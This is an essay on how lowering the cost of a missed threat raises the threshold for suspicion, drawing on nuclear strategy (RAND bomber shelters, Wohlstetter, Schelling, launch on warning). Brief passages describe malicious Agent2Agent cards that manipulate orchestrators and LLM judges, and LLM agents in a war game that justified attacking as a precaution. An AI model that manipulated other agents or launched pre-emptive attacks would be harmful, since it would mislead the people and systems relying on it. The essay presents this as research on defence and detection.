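# Lowering the cost of a missed threat so that agents can afford to trust

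## How the cost of a missed threat sets the threshold for suspicion

An agent often has to decide whether to treat a stranger as an enemy before it can find out whether the stranger is one. The agent may be a government watching a rival's bombers, a firm with a new trading partner, or an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools or accounts to act for a person or organization). It raises a false alarm if it acts against a harmless stranger, and it misses a threat if it takes a hostile stranger for a harmless one. How much evidence it should require before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and an agent that could not survive a missed threat has good reason to act on very little. Since about 1960, strategists and social scientists have studied how to make a missed threat less harmful, so that such an agent can risk waiting.

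Software agents already have to decide whether to trust one another. In April 2025 Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard through which one AI agent can find others and delegate work to them. An organization that offers an agent publishes an "agent card", a file describing what the agent can do. An orchestrator, the agent in charge of a job, reads the card and decides whether to hand over a task, with no human checking. Suppose a card states an accuracy of 94.7% without evidence. This may be ordinary boasting, or an attacker may have written it to get the task. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) write in *We Have All the Cards* that a missed attack may expose the rest of the job to a service that the attacker controls, while too many false alarms keep legitimate agents from getting work.

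### Four outcomes and one threshold

The orchestrator can act (refuse the agent) or wait (let it in and see what it does), and the agent behind the card is either hostile or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The other agent is hostile | The other agent is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Threat met in time: no extra loss | False alarm: extra loss F |
| **Wait** | Missed threat: extra loss M | Trust justified: no extra loss |

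F and M measure only the extra loss from making the wrong choice instead of the right one in the same circumstances. They exclude damage that a hostile agent would have done either way.

Write p for the probability that the other agent is hostile. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected extra loss is (1 − p)F. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, and its expected extra loss is pM. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

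p > F / (F + M).

The quantity on the right is the threshold, the probability of hostility above which the agent acts. The higher the threshold, the more trusting the agent. If F is 10 and M is 90, the threshold is 10%. Cutting M to 10 raises it to 50%, and cutting M to 2.5 raises it to 80%. On the same evidence, an orchestrator that puts the chance of malice at 30% should refuse the card in the first case and accept it in the other two.

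Researchers in several fields have arrived at this rule. Ellsberg's RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) called the threshold the "critical risk", the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would find striking and waiting equally good. Ellsberg thought a low critical risk was dangerous because every warning system sometimes gives ambiguous signs, and a government with a low enough threshold could rationally start a war over one of them.

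The rule also explains why frequent false alarms don't prove bad judgement. In Nesse's *The smoke detector principle* (2018), an animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack would cost 10,000. F is then 100 and M is 9,900, the cost of the attack minus the cost of fleeing, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms.

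In practice people can rarely put figures on F and M. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of needing treatment can ask whether failing to treat would be at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. At 6%, their figure for a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection, it would have to be about sixteen times as bad, and they advise waiting. A security team can ask the same question about a suspicious stranger without putting an exact figure on either mistake.

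In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assign costs to the mistakes made by staff who sort alerts in corporate security centres. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a needless investigation, an alert is worth investigating once the chance of an attack reaches about 9%. In their simulations on a public set of network records, cost-weighted losses were far lower with this threshold than with a simulated analyst who escalated only alerts scored at 70% or more. The size of that gain depends partly on the ten-to-one ratio, which they chose themselves, but the lower threshold would still do better at any ratio that makes missed attacks much more costly than needless investigations.

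The formula and everything built on it require F to be greater than zero. An agent that would gain from attacking even a harmless stranger has no reason to wait, however unlikely the threat, so lowering M will not restrain it. Lowering M helps agents that would prefer peace if they could be sure of it.

### Better evidence is a different remedy

A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or miss a real plane by taking it for a seagull. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work on bargaining and deterrence, Schelling (1960) pointed out that more money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but that on a given budget, guarding more tightly against one generally makes the other more likely.

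Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an observer tells the cases apart, from response bias, which is the observer's leaning towards one answer. Better detection improves sensitivity, while changing F or M shifts response bias. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a study of paranoia, applies the distinction to people judging whether faces look trustworthy, and notes that response bias shifts with the costs and benefits of each kind of answer.

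A detector changes the estimated probability that an agent card is malicious, but not the threshold at which an orchestrator refuses it. The strongest detector that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested, a language model acting as judge, caught 97.0% of the manipulations they had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign ones. Suppose that 5% of the cards an orchestrator meets are malicious. By Bayes' rule, a flagged card then has about a 75% chance of being malicious and an unflagged one less than 0.2%. An orchestrator with a threshold of 10% would refuse the flagged cards and admit the rest. One with a threshold of 80% would admit even the flagged cards, because a missed threat would do it so little harm compared with the loss of an honest helper.

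Detection also relies on evidence that the adversary helps to write, whereas changes in payoff do not. One kind of attack in the study is text that asks the automated judge for a favourable verdict. On a second, synthetic set of cards, nine language models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks, so an orchestrator with a poor judge learns little from a clean result. If the orchestrator removes confidential details from the task and can discard a bad answer, it loses less regardless of what the attacker has written.

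The two remedies are not wholly independent when people apply them. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is a widely used account of how states that want only safety come to threaten one another. Jervis argued that where attack has the advantage over defence and wars are frequent, statesmen become quick to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of aggression. High stakes then both lower the threshold for suspicion and inflate the estimate of p.

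### Three ways to change the payoffs

An agent can reduce the harm from misjudging a threat by becoming resilient (able to absorb an attack and recover), by making sure it could still retaliate after a first strike (an attack meant to disable it before it can respond), or by responding mildly at first.

| Measure | Effect on M | Effect on F | How the other side may react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing the loss | Falls, because the agent recovers | Little change | Attacks less if an attack now gains little; attacks more if it can keep what it takes and expects no quick answer |
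| Keeping a means of retaliation that survives a first strike | Falls, because waiting no longer costs the agent its power to respond | Little change | Attacks less, since punishment would follow anyway; grows more fearful if the same weapons could strike first |
| Answering first with a step that can be undone | Falls if the step gives some protection while the agent learns more | Falls sharply for that step | If harmless, can put up with it; if hostile, may probe further; may mistake it for the start of an attack |

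Resilience and survivable retaliation raise the threshold, as in the worked example. A reversible response mainly lowers F instead. With M at 90, cutting F from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 1%, so the agent acts more often. A harmless stranger is still better off if the agent only pauses briefly or asks for further proof, and saves its drastic response for stronger evidence. The agent then has three actions to choose from, so it needs a second threshold.

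### When the other side adjusts

Jervis made the general case for lowering M. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely as the loss from being cheated falls, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, and in the Stag Hunt, in which each would rather cooperate but only if the other does too. Part of his reasoning is that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to choose at the same moment as its rival. It can see what the rival does before responding, so it "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace."

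Jervis's main illustration is the contrast between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could let small wars and revolutions on the Continent run their course and stop an aggressor once its aims were plain. Austria had strong neighbours and restless subjects, and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. It claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other states, which Britain rejected. The two countries differed in more than vulnerability, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Jervis also described a case where money, rather than geography, would make waiting safer. A 1970s proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected this to make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to leave early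 for fear of being among the last.

Jervis also saw that a state nobody can hurt has a safe base from which to exploit others, and that its neighbours may arm in response. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state loses little when another cheats it but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down altogether. Such a state can be patient when it is cheated and still has a reason to cooperate.

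The threshold formula also treats p as a fact about the world, like the chance of rain. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy when the uncertainty comes from a rational opponent. Its example is a driver deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. If one side would always do better by switching, whatever pair of actions the two choose, then in equilibrium each side randomizes so as to leave the other indifferent between its options. Changing one player's payoffs therefore changes the other player's behaviour. On this account, heavier penalties lead to less policing and the same amount of crime.

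Lowering the cost of a missed threat may not help the defender if the adversary responds by attacking more often. Suppose an adversary gains from an attack only if the defender waits. The defender is indifferent between acting and waiting when p equals F/(F + M), so in equilibrium the rate of attack settles at the defender's threshold. With F at 10, cutting M from 90 to 10 raises attacks from 10% of encounters to 50%. If the defender loses 10 by acting, whether or not the threat is real, its average loss is 10 both before and after the cut, because the extra attacks cancel the benefit of resilience. This limiting case requires an adversary that knows the defender's costs and adjusts to them finely, and many strangers have no wish to attack at any threshold. To avoid the problem, a measure has to make attack unprofitable even against a defender who waits. Retaliation that survives a first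 strike can do that, and so can resilience that leaves the attacker nothing worth taking.

Often both parties have the same doubts about each other. In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, yet each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling assigned each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. F and M are then both 0.5, and the threshold is 50%. Both sides hold back if each has a 20% chance of attacking through error or irrationality, but both attack if that chance is 80%.

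In that simple version, mutual fear adds nothing to the original danger, because the known risk either is enough to provoke an attack or is not. Fallible warning systems change this. A side that feels more endangered will usually set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. That endangers the other side, which then adjusts its own alarm. Both would be safer if both were slower to react, but neither can easily verify that the other has slowed down. Language models can reason similarly. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. War often came early, and in the basic version of the game some agents justified attack as a precaution while others tried to keep the peace.

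An agent may therefore gain by reducing its *rival's* cost of a missed threat (M). In Schelling's analogy, two distrustful partners each put a lock on a shared vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Jervis reports that around 1960 some American analysts hoped, for similar reasons, that the Soviet Union would harden its missiles against attack. But he warned that a rival can use its new safety as a shield for hostile acts.

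Arms bought for deterrence can also lower a rival's threshold for suspicion. Ellsberg considered a plan to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet strike would have destroyed them on the ground, so they would have done little to reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. But they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. This would have raised the Soviet cost of a missed threat, so Soviet leaders would have preferred to strike first even when they were less sure that an American attack was coming.

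## Bomber shelters and retaliation that survives a first strike

In the early 1950s the United States counted on the bombers of its Strategic Air Command to deter a Soviet attack, but the aircraft stood in the open on a fairly small number of airfields. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) were analysts at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, they found that by the end of the decade about 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy more than 80% of the bombers. The Air Force planned to fly its aircraft away from an attack, but even improved radar near the targets would give only about three minutes' warning, too little time for the bombers to escape.

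A bomber force in that condition could hurt the Soviet Union only if it struck first. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that this "should make us rather trigger happy", and that it would make the Russians trigger happy too. Soviet leaders would know that the Americans had a reason to strike first, and their best protection would be to destroy the bombers on the ground. In the threshold formula, a vulnerable force raises M, the cost of a missed threat, for its owner. It also raises p, the rival's estimate of the probability of attack.

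### What the shelters bought

The proposed defence exploited the poor aim of early missiles. Engineers measure aim by the "circular error probable", or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the shots fall. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected a CEP of about three nautical miles at full range. That is good enough to hit a city, but not a small, strong target. If a bomb destroys an aircraft anywhere within a lethal radius R, the chance that one missile aimed at the aircraft will destroy it is

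1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²).

A half-megaton bomb would wreck an unsheltered bomber within 17,400 feet. That distance is nearly the same as the CEP, so the chance of destroying the bomber is a little under 50%. An underground shelter that could withstand a blast of 55 pounds per square inch (psi) would cut the lethal radius to 3,600 feet and the chance to about 3%. The radius falls to about a fifth, but the risk falls much further because the formula squares the ratio of the lethal radius to the CEP.

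The 55-psi shelter was a cross-shaped pit with sliding concrete doors and a hydraulic lift to lower the plane into it. It cost roughly $567,000. Wohlstetter and Hoffman simulated random bomb drops on whole bases and found that this shelter cut the expected damage from one bomb about sevenfold. Spreading the aircraft around a base without shelters helped little, because each bomb wrecked such a large area. The toughest shelters were hypothetical and were supposed to fail only inside the bomb's crater or on its lip. Combined with dispersal, they cut the damage about 200-fold, so that a two-megaton bomb would destroy on average a quarter of one aircraft out of 65. Nobody yet knew what these shelters would cost or whether engineers could build them.

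Wohlstetter and Hoffman then assumed a larger attack. If the Soviet Union spent as much on missiles as the American medium bombers cost over three years, it could fire a salvo of roughly 300. If every missile worked, the salvo would destroy 30% of the force in moderate shelters and about 2% in the toughest ones.

These results can illustrate how protection moves the threshold. Suppose a mistaken war (F) does 100 units of harm, and waiting (M) does one unit of harm for each per cent of the force lost.

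| Protection | Missiles in the attack | Force lost by waiting | Threshold for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 150 | 80% | 56% |
| Moderate shelters | About 300 | 30% | 77% |
| Toughest shelters | About 300 | 2% | 98% |

The units are invented, and the 80% figure assumes an attack half as large as the other two, so the table understates the shelters' effect. It also counts only bombers. Leaders who thought losing the force meant losing the country would put M far higher, and their threshold without shelters would be far below 56%.

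Shelters also give the other side less reason to attack. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected a protected force to be able to destroy much of the Soviet economy whether it struck first or second. Soviet leaders would then gain little from a surprise attack even if the Americans waited, so p would fall while the threshold rose.

*Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a larger RAND study published two years later, estimated that 250 missiles could destroy 80% of an unprotected force. If the force had 200-psi shelters and the missiles had a CEP of five nautical miles, the attacker would need 16,800. A 200-psi shelter for a B-52, the largest American bomber, would cost about $1.6 million, compared with $900,000 for a 50-psi shelter.

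RAND also warned against relying on shelters alone. Fallout from a missile attack could keep crews underground for two hours or more at half the bases, and Soviet bombers could then attack over a third of the bases before the aircraft there had taken off. RAND therefore recommended some fifty measures, including wider radar cover, spare airfields, better communications and a film of running water to wash fallout off the pavement. The whole programme would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The same money would have bought 90 more B-52s and 60 tankers, but if none of that larger force was on alert when the attack came, the surviving aircraft could destroy at most about 8% of the force's targets.

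### Six conditions for striking back

It took strategists some years to see that a country can own nuclear weapons and still be unable to retaliate. In a 1968 letter, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) printed in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Wohlstetter traced the confusion to a report that American atomic scientists wrote in 1944. In one passage, a country that loses New York or Chicago destroys the aggressor's cities the next day. In another, two men with machine guns face each other in a room 100 feet square, and whoever fires first wins. The scientists did not notice that the two pictures conflict, since firing first wins only if it disables the other gunner. The economist Jacob Viner saw part of the problem in 1945, when he asked what difference it would make if one country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon. But he assumed that the weapons would survive. Wohlstetter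 reserved the phrase "capacity to strike second" for a force that can hit back after a nuclear attack on the force itself. This history is Wohlstetter's own account, and in it he credits himself with the distinction.

Wohlstetter (1958) made the argument publicly in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The "balance of terror" was the popular belief that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made total war almost impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the Americans only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even if each stood at a separate base, in a shelter that could survive anything except being inside a bomb's crater, its chance of surviving so large an attack would be about one in a million.

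According to Wohlstetter, a force can strike second only if it meets six conditions.

1. It must run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without intolerable risks of accident or false alarm.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory and complete the mission.
5. It must get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
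6. It must destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated people.

A force that meets only five of the six requirements does not deter, and a measure that helps with one can make another harder to meet. The Polaris submarine, which the US Navy was then developing, could hide from an attack better than almost anything else, but it would have more trouble receiving orders because the enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. Its missiles were small, so they carried few decoys and did less damage to sheltered targets. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the inhabitants had good blast shelters.

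Dispersal had a different drawback. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one $16 million missile might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would lose about ten times what the attacker spent, and building more bases could not offset that disadvantage for long.

Wohlstetter was just as critical of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe, the kind of unprotected weapon that Ellsberg later analysed. They "would not be able to deter any attack which they could not survive", and Soviet planners might have concluded that the missiles were meant for a first strike.

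He conceded that protecting bombers by keeping them on alert, scattering them and moving them around makes an accident more likely. He therefore supported the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received an order to continue. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), he added that retaliatory forces should rely mainly on hardness, dispersal, mobility and concealment, because a force that needs warning to survive may have to act on a false alarm. Schelling also stressed this danger.

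### Did RAND overstate the danger?

RAND assumed far more Soviet missiles than there turned out to be. Its 1956 study called its assumptions about Soviet strength "reasonable-to-low", yet it examined attacks by 250 and 500 intercontinental missiles in about 1960–61. In September 1961 a US National Intelligence Estimate put the actual Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Wohlstetter had by then criticized the phrase "missile gap", in notes on John F. Kennedy's speeches that Zarate and Sokolski also printed. He argued that counting each side's missiles before an attack does not show what the victim would have left afterwards. This is a good point, but it does not excuse the forecast, since the 1954 result depended on the Soviet Union having about 150 missiles. The bombers were still vulnerable in the meantime, as RAND had also found ways for Soviet aircraft to get through gaps in the radar and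 catch them on the ground.

Whether Soviet leaders would have attacked a weak force is harder to judge. The diplomat George Kennan called American concern about surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and that its leaders might see a surprise strike as the lesser risk if they faced defeat in a smaller war or feared an American attack. RAND pointed to Pearl Harbor. Japanese planners had debated whether their chances were 60–40 or 40–60. Most leaned towards the lower figure, but they went ahead. Less than two weeks before the attack, American staff officers had judged the hazards too great for Japan.

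The Soviet Union never launched a first strike, but that fits either view, because the United States had protected much of its own missile force by the time the Soviet Union had a large one. The argument for protection does not depend on an aggressive enemy. Even two governments that want only safety can each be afraid to let the other strike first, a situation Wohlstetter compared to a Western gun duel. Spending 5% of the budget to get out of that situation looks reasonable even if RAND's estimate of the danger was several times too high.

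### Accurate missiles against hardened targets

Wohlstetter and Hoffman knew that shelters work only as long as the enemy's aim is poor. A bomber dropping a 25-megaton bomb with a CEP of 1,500 feet would destroy about half the aircraft on their best-protected base. They expected missiles to become that accurate eventually, and thought the shelters would remain useful until about the end of the 1960s.

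By the formula, a shelter's protection falls abruptly as missiles become more accurate. Suppose a shelter reduces the lethal radius of a half-megaton bomb to 600 feet, as the toughest design was meant to do. With a CEP of three nautical miles, one missile has less than one chance in a thousand of destroying the aircraft inside. With a CEP of 600 feet the chance is 50%, and with 300 feet it is 94%. Stronger concrete helps little at that accuracy, because no practical shelter survives inside the crater.

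China's new silos face this problem today. Private researchers found its three large silo fields in commercial satellite images, so the United States knows where they are. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an attack on them with the warheads that American submarines carry, and concludes that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive. That result depends on assumed figures for warhead accuracy and silo hardness. It is the opposite of RAND's finding that shelters could force an attacker to use thousands of extra missiles.

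### Submarines, mobile missiles and AI-aided tracking

A submarine on patrol does not need to withstand an accurate missile, because the enemy does not know where to aim. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes two ways of keeping missile submarines safe. American boats spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and an enemy would have to spend enormous sums merely to begin looking for them. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect and have to leave from ports near American allies, so they patrol mainly in "bastions", seas close to home where friendly aircraft, ships and mines can threaten the American submarines that would hunt them.

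Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it exposes them over the next 20 years. A navy can install and maintain sensors more easily off its own coast than across a distant ocean, and the hunted side can add noise, jamming and decoys at every stage of a search. Nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He finds that only AI that processes the sound from passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improves detection, and only gradually. Warming may also help submarines hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that it is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of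 the areas studied.

China is nevertheless trying to make its nearby waters "transparent". Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes a planned network to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI combining their data. Most of it is still in research or prototyping. Horowitz doubts that AI will make whole oceans transparent, because communication underwater is so difficult, but regards the programme as a clear long-term threat to American undersea superiority. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, likewise judges that Chinese anti-submarine forces are uneven but improving and that the American advantage is eroding.

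Some Chinese articles go much further and claim, according to Asia Times, that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, pointed out that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it was looking for.

Forecasts about the pace of research are more worrying. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A country with a lead in AI might then build the means for a disarming strike before its rival could respond. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead is large enough. Submarine programmes move far more slowly. *Preserving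 security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of the new American missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, with the class due to serve until late in the century.

These forecasts conflict with the reassuring studies less than they seem to. Sanchez assesses technologies already in the debate, which gives little basis for predicting what much faster invention might produce. Stefanick's confidence in American submarines rests partly on the cost of searching for them, and a tenfold fall in that cost would weaken his argument. But cheaper searches would not remove the ocean's background noise, and a defender with equally good AI could also build decoys and jammers cheaply. The danger is therefore greatest if one side gets well ahead, and a government that expects to fall behind may feel pressure to act before that happens.

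Stupples believes that AI is already making the oceans transparent, and that this could either increase stability by making surprise attack less tempting or start a new race to preserve secrecy. For missile submarines, the pessimistic outcome looks more likely. If each side could find the other's submarines, both would again have a reason to strike first, as in the gun duel. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are exposed has the same reason to strike early as one whose submarines really are.

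A conventional war at sea could create that belief. Chinese attack submarines and missile submarines operate in some of the same waters. Stefanick cites a warning that American operations against the attack submarines could threaten the missile submarines too, raising the risk of nuclear escalation. One suggested remedy is for the United States to limit its anti-submarine operations there, which would mean giving up some of its advantage in a conventional war.

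A missile on a truck also depends on staying hidden. Satellites and machine learning make these trucks easier to track, although finding them is still much harder than hitting a silo. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of American mobile launchers against Chinese forces as an open question. Those launchers belong to army and marine units that would fight close to the enemy, so the problem may be less severe for nuclear missiles deep inside Russia or China.

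Russia has tried another approach with the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take roundabout routes to avoid radar and missile defences. It mainly addresses Wohlstetter's fifth condition, getting through to the target. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to strike back, even without the missile. Launching it early in a crisis to keep it safe might deter an attack, but an opponent could read the launch as preparation for one. Sending submarines to sea or trucks out of their garages carries the same risk. Such moves lower a state's own M but may raise its rival's estimate of p, so the state does better to have its protection in place before a crisis begins.

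### Safety from total war and the risk of smaller attacks

The ability to retaliate after a first strike may protect a country from total war but leave it more exposed to lesser attacks. The political scientist Glenn Snyder made this argument in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". When neither side can gain by a nuclear first strike, each may feel freer to start a limited war, because the other will not risk its own destruction by responding with a nuclear strike. Scholars now call this the stability–instability paradox. It is closely related to Jervis's worry that a state could use its new safety as a shield for hostile acts.

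Wohlstetter had already accepted part of this in 1958. He wrote that once the Soviet Union could devastate American cities, few people would believe a threat to answer a minor attack with all-out nuclear war, so he wanted the United States to spend more on conventional forces. But he rejected the conclusion that little wars were likely and a general war improbable. A side that is losing a limited war may come to think that waiting has grown more dangerous, and so become more willing to strike first. Snyder himself saw that the paradox could also work in reverse, because governments may be deterred from starting a small war if they fear it could escalate step by step to a nuclear one.

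The most debated case is the Kargil war of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Many writers treat the war as an example of Snyder's paradox. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that it showed nearly the opposite. In his view, Pakistan was counting on the danger of nuclear escalation to restrain India and bring in outside powers, so a more stable nuclear balance would have made the venture less attractive. On either reading, India's nuclear weapons did not prevent the incursion, and India had to send infantry, artillery and aircraft to recover the heights.

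## Waiting out a false alarm instead of launching on warning

Forces that can hit back after a first strike give a government time to check whether an attack is real. When its radar shows incoming missiles, a government without such forces must choose between launching on warning, before any missiles land, and riding out the attack until explosions confirm it. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that the pressure to choose quickly is more dangerous than whatever set off the alarm.

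### Accidents and decisions

Schelling wrote in 1960 that novelists had done more than analysts to explain how a nuclear war might start by accident. In Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, one of the books he discussed, an American general tries to commit his country to a war he thinks is inevitable. People also worried that a meteor might look like a missile on radar, or that a bomb might fall from an aircraft in peacetime. Schelling replied that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can only prompt somebody to decide, so governments can change what leaders stand to lose by waiting, besides preventing accidents.

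A leader who has just received an alarm compares the war he could start now with the worse war he would suffer if he waited and the alarm proved real. Deterrence is therefore harder in a crisis than on an ordinary day, because an attack must look unattractive even as insurance against being attacked first. The damage that American forces could do after a Soviet attack discourages that attack, but the damage they could do by striking first gives a frightened Soviet leader a reason to attack sooner.

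The fear of accidental war rests on the assumption that whoever starts the war gains an enormous advantage. If a leader loses nothing by striking an hour later, he can wait for better evidence that an alarm is real. If he would lose a great deal, he is under pressure to treat the alarm as real, and he knows that the other side's leaders feel the same pressure.

A force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Critics said this made accidents more likely, and he accepted the point for the sake of argument. But with some bombers safely in the air, American leaders would have less reason to act on ambiguous evidence. Soviet leaders could be calmer too, because the main reason they could expect the Americans to attack was fear of a Soviet attack.

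Later accidents fit the distinction. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Both crashes spread radioactive material, but neither led to war. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that Congress restricted exercises after the accidents, and that the Air Force may no longer fly training missions with real nuclear weapons.

### How much surprise is worth

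Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, had already worked out how the value of surprise limits the risk a side can tolerate before it attacks first. In the example of the householder and the burglar, h is both what a successful surprise attacker gains and what the victim loses. With peace still worth 1 and a simultaneous attack 0, F is 1 − h, M is h, and the threshold is 1 − h. If h is 0.9, a side should attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will. If h is 0.1, it can wait until the chance passes 90%.

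A side may even gain by losing its ability to attack by surprise. In one of Schelling's examples, h is 0.5, and a fairly steady player faces an erratic one with a 60% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If the steady player waits, it has a 40% chance of getting 1 and a 60% chance of getting −0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Attacking has an expected payoff of 0.2, because it might catch the other player unprepared. The steady player therefore attacks, the erratic player foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0.

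If the steady player could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth nothing, so its threshold would rise from 50% to 67% and it would wait. The erratic player, knowing this, would have no reason to attack deliberately, and both would do better on average. A government can be more patient when its rival's forces would survive a surprise attack, because it has less to gain from trying one.

### Warning or survivability

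A country can preserve its ability to retaliate by detecting an attack early enough to react or by building weapons that can survive a surprise attack. In 1960 the United States was doing both. Radar, satellites that would detect the heat of a missile launch, and a "bomb alarm" that would instantly report nuclear explosions on American soil were supposed to give forces a few minutes to get away. Underground silos, mobile missiles, submarines and airborne bombers depended much less on this warning.

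The two approaches are partly substitutes, since either can convince an enemy that he will be hit back, and money spent on one is not available for the other. But a force that relies on warning survives an attack only if somebody acts on the warning. Leaders with fifteen minutes to respond can launch and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the force if the attack is real. Better electronics do not remove this choice. Schelling pointed out that the person in charge may be too indecisive, or too wise, to react as fast as the equipment.

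Schelling said that survivable weapons give "double security". Their owner can take time after an alarm to find out what happened. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to fear a hasty launch or to rush its own. If a force must fire within minutes, the rival worries about false alarms in a system it does not control.

This complicated the case for disarmament. Fewer weapons may mean fewer accidents, but a force small enough for one strike to destroy makes its owner prone to act hastily, which its rival has to worry about. Budget cuts can also weaken the communications and safeguards that prevent mistakes.

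Schelling acknowledged that patience could weaken deterrence against a deliberate attack, since an enemy who expects a slow, measured response, and thinks he could surrender partway through, may find war less frightening. He did not consider this objection decisive. Leaders who might attack out of panic are easier to hold back if they believe the other side will respond to ambiguous events with care.

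### What the nuclear powers keep as an option

American planners moved towards launch on warning anyway. A declassified 1968 history of Strategic Air Command suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, which might keep American land-based missiles from launching (National Security Archive, 2019). Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, launch on warning and "launch under attack", which means firing while an attack is in progress, became part of the main American war plan. Officials now generally use the second term.

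Commanders have very little time to decide whether to launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, put missile flight times at 12 to 30 minutes and described the American procedure as "going to war by checklist". Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase but shared Blair's worry about how commanders would perform under such stress.

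American policy allows the country to ride out a nuclear attack before responding. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country keeps the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but does not depend on it for a credible response. It also tells planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch early. Land-based missiles remain on alert every day, however, so a president could fire them on a warning.

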